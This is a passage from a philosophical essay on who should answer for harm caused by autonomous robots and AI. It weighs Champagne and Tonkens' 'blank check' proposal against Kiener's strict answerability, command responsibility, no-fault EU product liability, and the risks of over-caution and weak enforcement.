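These safeguards make her consent much better than a signature on an employment contract, but they don't resolve Kiener's first objection. Taddeo and Blanchard say it would be unfair to require people to take responsibility for effects that no one could foresee. Accepting it voluntarily may remove the unfairness, but a careful officer doesn't make a harsh judgment of her character true by accepting it.

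Taddeo and Blanchard also forbid the gambit for lethal weapons, because whoever takes it gambles with other people's lives. Civilians have a right not to be attacked, and using a weapon that may choose the wrong targets doesn't respect that right. Soldiers are a harder case, since some philosophers think they give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that even if soldiers give it up, they do so on the understanding that the enemy will follow certain rules and won't kill them as an unintended result of a gamble someone else lost.

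The distinction between lethal and nonlethal weapons is less clear than this suggests, because Taddeo and Blanchard base it on a weapon's purpose. A system designed to disable trucks counts as nonlethal even if it might kill a driver. They allow the gambit only after the armed forces have reduced that risk as far as possible, but it still involves some gambling with lives.

Still, their objection raises a problem that refining the signer's consent can't solve. The general can agree to risk her own freedom, but she can't consent on behalf of the civilians in the town. Champagne and Tonkens borrow the phrase "moral gambit" but don't discuss the ban on lethal weapons, even though killer robots were their original subject. They could reply that they never endorsed using such weapons, but then a valid blank check doesn't show that activating the robot was permissible.

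### Kiener's later account of faultless harm

Kiener (2024) has since developed a different account of what people owe when they cause harm without fault. In *AI and Responsibility*, he argues that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this "strict moral answerability" because it doesn't depend on fault. As in his earlier work, answering means explaining and perhaps apologizing, not accepting punishment.

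Williams's truck driver meets both conditions. He hit the child, and like all drivers he had a duty to try to avoid accidents. If the child's parents ask, he owes them an answer, even if only that he did his best and couldn't control what happened. To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promise to take your children to the beach and can't, your reason for taking them remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologizing. Similarly, the driver can't undo the accident, but he can acknowledge his connection to the child's death.

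Kiener thinks that many people will be answerable in this way when an AI system causes harm. In one example, a self-driving car speeds up because its software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear weather. It then skids because its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tires with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner both owe the victims an answer, and that adding more contributors would not remove either one's obligation. He therefore now believes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

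It is less clear that this works for the robots that Champagne and Tonkens have in mind. Kiener's car misreads the road, whereas their robots choose their own goals. When an adult freely decides to commit a crime, people don't usually say that his teacher caused it. But Champagne and Tonkens can't consistently make this objection, because they count merely activating a robot as a sufficient connection to what it does.

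In the article, Kiener also changes his view of what a declaration can do. In 2022, he thought people could create a duty to answer by taking it on. He now says the strongest objection to such views is that no one can create responsibility out of nothing. According to Kiener, the duty may already exist, but so many people have it that holding all of them to it is impractical and choosing a few is arbitrary. Someone who takes responsibility solves this problem by giving the others permission to turn to her.

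The most defensible role for a blank check is probably to give the victims' families someone to question first. The general who signs in advance agrees to be that person, but signing doesn't add to her guilt. If the questioning reveals that she ignored a test, the families can blame her for that.

Kiener develops these ideas at book length in *Moral Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The book starts from the "Lorry Driver Paradox", three claims based on Williams's example that are each plausible but can't all be true. Kiener offers strict moral answerability as the best solution. He also draws on law, including the rules under which states waive their immunity from foreign courts. A state that waives immunity lets a court hear the case against it without admitting wrongdoing, which is a better model for the careful general than a guilty plea.

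Champagne and Tonkens would say that an explanation is not enough when a robot has killed people. Kiener responds that once a society has a fair and workable way of making people answer for such harms, it is hard to see what blaming someone who is not at fault would add. The victims' families might reply that they want someone to suffer for what happened. That wish is understandable, but it doesn't show that the general deserves to suffer.

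## Shared responsibility, legal liability and the claim of better deterrence

Champagne and Tonkens also defend the blank check on practical grounds. A person who will go to prison if a robot misbehaves has a strong reason to prevent that while she still can. She might extend the robot's training, or refuse to switch it on until she is confident that it shares human values. They claim that none of the other four stances creates this incentive. Pretense directs attention to the robot and away from humans. People who frame someone else know that they will escape blame. Scapegoating and martyrdom happen only after the disaster, when it is too late to prevent it.

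The last of these reasons would count against all punishment, since punishment always comes after the harm, yet people obey speed limits because they expect fines. A penalty deters carelessness if people expect it beforehand and can make it less likely by taking care. This better explains why scapegoating deters so poorly. If a crowd chooses its victims at random, a careful manager is as likely to suffer as a careless one. But it also means a law could deter people as well as a blank check does, without anyone having to volunteer.

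Suppose the director of the shopping mall can pay for extra testing before she activates the security robot. In this invented example, testing costs 10 and cuts the chance that the robot will injure someone from 4% to 1%. If she faces a penalty P for an injury, testing lowers her expected penalty by 0.03 × P, so it is worth the cost if P is more than about 333. The calculation is the same whether she faces the penalty because she vouched for the robot or because a law imposes it.

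Vouching might still affect her in ways the numbers don't measure. She may take a public promise more seriously than a statute, and she can't say she didn't know about the promise. But Champagne and Tonkens give no evidence for this, and say only that it "seems reasonable to assume" that a signer would work hard to prevent harm.

### Holding many people responsible

None of the five options the article compares holds many people responsible at once. Champagne and Tonkens see this as running into the "problem of many hands", which is that when many people each contribute a little to a harm, it is hard to say who should answer for it. The blank check avoids this problem by identifying one person, but then the others have less to fear. The mall director may know nothing about software, while the engineer who could have fixed the robot faces no penalty. A sensible director would demand evidence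 from the engineer before signing, but if she doesn't understand software, she may not know what to ask for.

One alternative is to hold the organization responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible for what it does if it meets three conditions:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge its options.
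3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

Taddeo and Blanchard object that the people who design, build and use an AI system often don't act as one group. Some may not know what the finished system will do, and holding the group responsible would burden people who never shared its intentions. Taddeo and Blanchard also insist that individuals must answer for what happens in war, and quote the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that men, not "abstract entities", commit crimes against international law.

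Their first objection is stronger against a loose network of suppliers than against a single company. A robot manufacturer has a board that sees test results and decides whether to sell. The company can meet List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility for that decision, even if it had no control over the robot's attack on the shopper. And if fines on companies eventually hurt humans, as Champagne and Tonkens say, the fines should also deter those humans.

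An organization can also be penalized for more than one disaster. Champagne and Tonkens note that a single AI could run many robots at once, and ask whether it would be enough for one person, such as Elon Musk, to accept responsibility for all of them. They leave the question open. One signer is probably not enough for deterrence, because someone already facing life in prison for a first massacre can be punished little further for a second.

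### Responsibility along the chain of command

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) argues that autonomous weapons can fit into the system armies already use to divide responsibility by rank. Developers would answer for a weapon's design, and civilian and military superiors for how they used and constrained it.

Taddeo and Blanchard see two problems. Commanders are supposed to bear more responsibility because they have more information, but details about a weapon may get lost as reports move up the ranks. A junior officer may therefore understand the risks better than a general. They think better procedures could fix this. The more serious problem is that commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes only if they had effective control, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. No one can foresee and prevent everything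 an unpredictable weapon might do.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, suggests a way around the second problem. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave a certain order, and would not happen if she didn't give it. A general who sends a weapon to patrol a region doesn't control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in a slightly different situation it might have bombed another target or none. But she does control whether anyone faces the risk, because without her order the weapon would bomb no one. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random, and who is plainly responsible despite having no control over which victim dies.

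Himmelreich adds a case with better intentions, since the killer wanted someone to die. A mountain rescue commander orders rangers to attempt a risky rescue of an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for taking the risk but is not necessarily to blame, though a negligent or reckless decision would be blameworthy.

This account gives the general a reason to be careful, because she knows she will have to defend her decision. It doesn't require her to volunteer, and it makes her answer for something she controlled. A general with a good defense can expect to avoid punishment, which makes the account fairer than a blank check but may also make it a weaker deterrent.

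### Distributed responsibility without fault

Many small decisions, each harmless by itself, can combine to cause a disaster that no one intended. The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes holding everyone in the network fully responsible for the result, whether or not they were at fault. He wants to give them all a reason to improve what the network does, not to punish them. His proposal therefore has a built-in incentive to take care, as the blank check does, although the blank check may be the only one with such an incentive among the five proposals that Champagne and Tonkens compare.

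Floridi doesn't divide the responsibility into shares, which affects whether contributors have enough reason to take precautions. Suppose ten contributors to the mall's robot would split a penalty of 400 equally. An engineer who could do the extra testing at a cost of 10 would then face a penalty of 40. Testing would save her only 1.2 on average, so she wouldn't do it. If each contributor faced the full 400, testing would save her 12 on average, and she would do it.

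Taddeo and Blanchard doubt that investigators could always work out who had influenced a weapon's behavior, especially if a state kept its records secret. They also argue that Floridi's scheme can't justify blame or praise, because the people in the network didn't intend the outcome. That is a good reason to think the scheme doesn't close the responsibility gap as Sparrow understood it, but it might still make people careful. A greater worry is that without punishment, people's incentive to be careful depends on how much they mind being responsible.

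### Too many responsible people

Kiener's claim that AI produces an abundance of responsibility also depends on the view that each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become responsible. Here he follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that responsibility is divided like a pie. Kiener thinks that a self-driving car's testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants, as well as its engineers and users, may owe its victims an answer. People who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and the victims may reasonably approach them first.

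Kiener expects this arrangement to encourage diligence, but it leaves out people whose faulty work happens not to cause the harm. In one of his examples, a glitch in the operator's settings makes a car speed up. The engineer's backup system was also faulty and would have made the car speed up if the settings hadn't. Kiener holds that only the operator must answer for the result, because the backup played no part in it. That seems right about who caused this crash, but anyone trying to prevent another would want to question the engineer too.

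Champagne and Tonkens wrote before Kiener published this argument, but their article suggests a reply. They say that if anyone can connect a specific person to a robot's act, the robot was not truly autonomous, and existing rules about tools can deal with the case. The abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes would then exist only for machines that never created a responsibility gap.

The signer of a blank check also has a traceable connection to what the robot does, because she switched it on. If her connection is compatible with the robot's autonomy, the engineer's and the tester's connections should be too. Champagne and Tonkens could answer that only control over the particular act rules out autonomy. But Kiener doesn't require that kind of control, and Himmelreich explicitly denies that the commander has it.

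### Compensation and no-fault liability

Champagne and Tonkens also briefly consider whether a society could stop looking for someone to blame and just ensure that victims are compensated. If a robot injures a shopper, someone owes her a debt, and once they pay it the matter is closed, whether or not the robot can suffer. They accept that many societies have remained stable with such a system, but think it would bypass justice as well as the question of consciousness.

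They give the example of a pit bull that attacks someone. To prosecute the owner, people need to know whether he had leashed the dog securely or recklessly let it loose. The example shows that compensation can leave out the owner's fault, which is important, but it gives no reason to punish an owner who leashed his dog properly. And a court can order compensation while reckless owners are also prosecuted.

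Compensation avoids Kiener's objection to the blank check, because people can owe money without being guilty of anything. It also deters carelessness, since a director who must pay an injured shopper 400 has the same reason to test the robot as one who faces any other penalty of 400. Insurance could weaken that reason, unless the insurer charged less for tested robots, whereas no one can insure against prison.

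The European Union has adopted a no-fault rule of this kind. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for injuries from defective products, including software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from December 9.

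If the mall's robot falls under the directive, the shopper must prove that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. She won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether the robot was defective, courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts must presume it, as long as she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but it can't use a contract to escape liability. If several companies are liable for the same injury, she can hold each liable for the full amount.

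One exception that is especially relevant to autonomous robots lets a manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This might exclude some kinds of harm that no one had thought of but that a blank check would cover. A court could reply, as Champagne and Tonkens do, that everyone knows an autonomous robot may behave unpredictably.

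A manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so the directive may not cover harm during testing. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate in Europe over who should answer for harm before commercial deployment. A blank check has an advantage here because it takes effect before anyone activates the robot, even for a test.

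The directive also leaves out purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability and that its lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

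### Whether an announced rule is framing or consent

In Champagne and Tonkens' classification, a liability law looks like framing, because lawmakers decide before the harm who will have to pay. But the choice isn't arbitrary, since the law applies to whoever makes the product, and a company that dislikes the terms can decide not to sell. Champagne and Tonkens object that general consent to society's rules doesn't single out one person to answer for one robot, but a product liability rule identifies the robot's maker as responsible.

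A company that sells a robot under such a rule still isn't quite vouching for the robot, since it may oppose the rule and obey only because it has to. The rule is fair mainly because the company knows about it beforehand, profits from the robot and can make it safer, none of which requires the company to promise anything.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to choosing people in advance. The code requires AI providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. Champagne and Tonkens make an exception for duties that come with a job, so by their account an employee who freely accepts one of these roles is not being framed.

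People in these roles manage risk and don't promise to take the blame. But the code requires providers to give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Champagne and Tonkens include no such requirement in the blank check. A signer without a testing budget would have a strong incentive to prevent harm but little ability to do so, except by leaving the robot off.

### The risk of too much caution

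Leaving the robot off is not always best. Suppose the penalty in the toy example is 400, and the director personally gains 12 from activating the robot. The table shows her expected gain or loss under that arrangement and two alternatives.

| Arrangement | If she tests and activates | If she activates without testing | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank check, gain of 12 | 12 − 10 − 4 = −2 | 12 − 16 = −4 | Leave the robot off |
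| Blank check, gain of 15 | 15 − 10 − 4 = 1 | 15 − 16 = −1 | Test and activate |
| Penalty only if she skipped the testing, gain of 12 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 16 = −4 | Test and activate |

Under the first arrangement, nobody activates the robot, even if the public would gain 100 from it. If an injury does 400 worth of harm to the victim, the expected harm after testing is only 4, so the public loses a lot. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the person deciding whether to activate the robot will activate it without testing if the penalty is below 300 and leave it off if the penalty is above 300.

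A larger reward solves the problem. Champagne and Tonkens mention that people could praise and reward a signer whose robot does well, but they set this aside for simplicity. Reward deserves more attention, because a signer who bears all the risk and receives little of the benefit has good reason not to sign.

Punishing only fault also solves the problem, because the director can avoid the penalty by testing the robot. Kiener's view that blame requires fault may lead to better incentives as well as fairer blame. However, this assumes that a court can tell how much testing she should have done, which it may not be able to do if no one understands the robot well. A penalty that allows no excuses could then work better, since it also encourages precautions that a court wouldn't think of.

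In *A Moral Bind?*, a reply to Taddeo and Blanchard, Chomanski (2023) compares the problem to drug approval. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration argue that its officials get blamed for approving a dangerous drug but not for the deaths that occur while a good drug waits. In the early 1980s, Henry Miller led the agency's review of genetically engineered insulin. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, though the average review then took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the drug approved by going to the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on vacation.

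Soldiers may be less cautious than drug regulators, but Chomanski thinks that fear of blame affects them too. He discusses the massacre of about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys near Srebrenica, which took place despite the UN peacekeepers based nearby. The UN later allowed most of its missions to use lethal force to protect civilians, but they have rarely done so. He quotes two legal scholars who say this is partly because peacekeepers "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction". Chomanski doesn't claim that this fear was the main reason for the failure at Srebrenica.

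Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who refuses to use AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have "dirty hands", meaning that the refusal can be a moral failure. Accepting blame in advance for harm by robots doesn't make anyone answerable for that refusal.

Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection about over-caution and reply that people can still use less autonomous robots, which might provide "most or all" of the same benefits. If a simpler robot gave the public 90 of the 100 in the toy example, leaving the autonomous one off would lose only 10. If it gave only 20, the reply would be much less convincing. The reply therefore works best where autonomy adds little and a blank check is hardly needed. It is weakest in the situations that worried Sparrow, where enemy jamming or the speed of combat makes human oversight impractical.

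### Whether anyone would enforce the promise

Chomanski also worries about the opposite, that armed forces wouldn't punish anyone. On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, but its investigation found no violation of law. The defense secretary accepted two senior commanders' recommendation not to punish anyone.

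Chomanski thinks this reflects how military justice works. He cites a report in which Amnesty International found that the US system relies heavily on soldiers to report their own side's violations. Commanders decide whether cases go to trial, even though an investigation might call their judgment into question. Outside scrutiny is limited, and in 2010 only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time. He expects even less attention when a robot causes damage without killing anyone.

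Weak enforcement reverses the result of the toy example. If the director thinks there is only a 25% chance that anyone will impose the penalty of 400, her expected penalty after an injury is 100. Testing then lowers her expected penalty by 3 but costs 10, so she activates the robot without testing it. Testing is worth its cost only if the chance of punishment after an injury is above about 83%.

Chomanski says only in passing that Champagne and Tonkens' proposal raises similar concerns. Champagne and Tonkens admit that powerful people often escape punishment, but reply that this would affect all five stances and that the blank check at least identifies the right person. The blank check might have helped after the Kabul strike, because no one would have needed to find a violation of law before punishing the signer. But someone would still have had to enforce the promise. An injured shopper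 can sue a manufacturer herself. In the original military proposal, however, the signer is a high-ranking military or political figure, and the people who would have to punish the signer may be the signer's subordinates.
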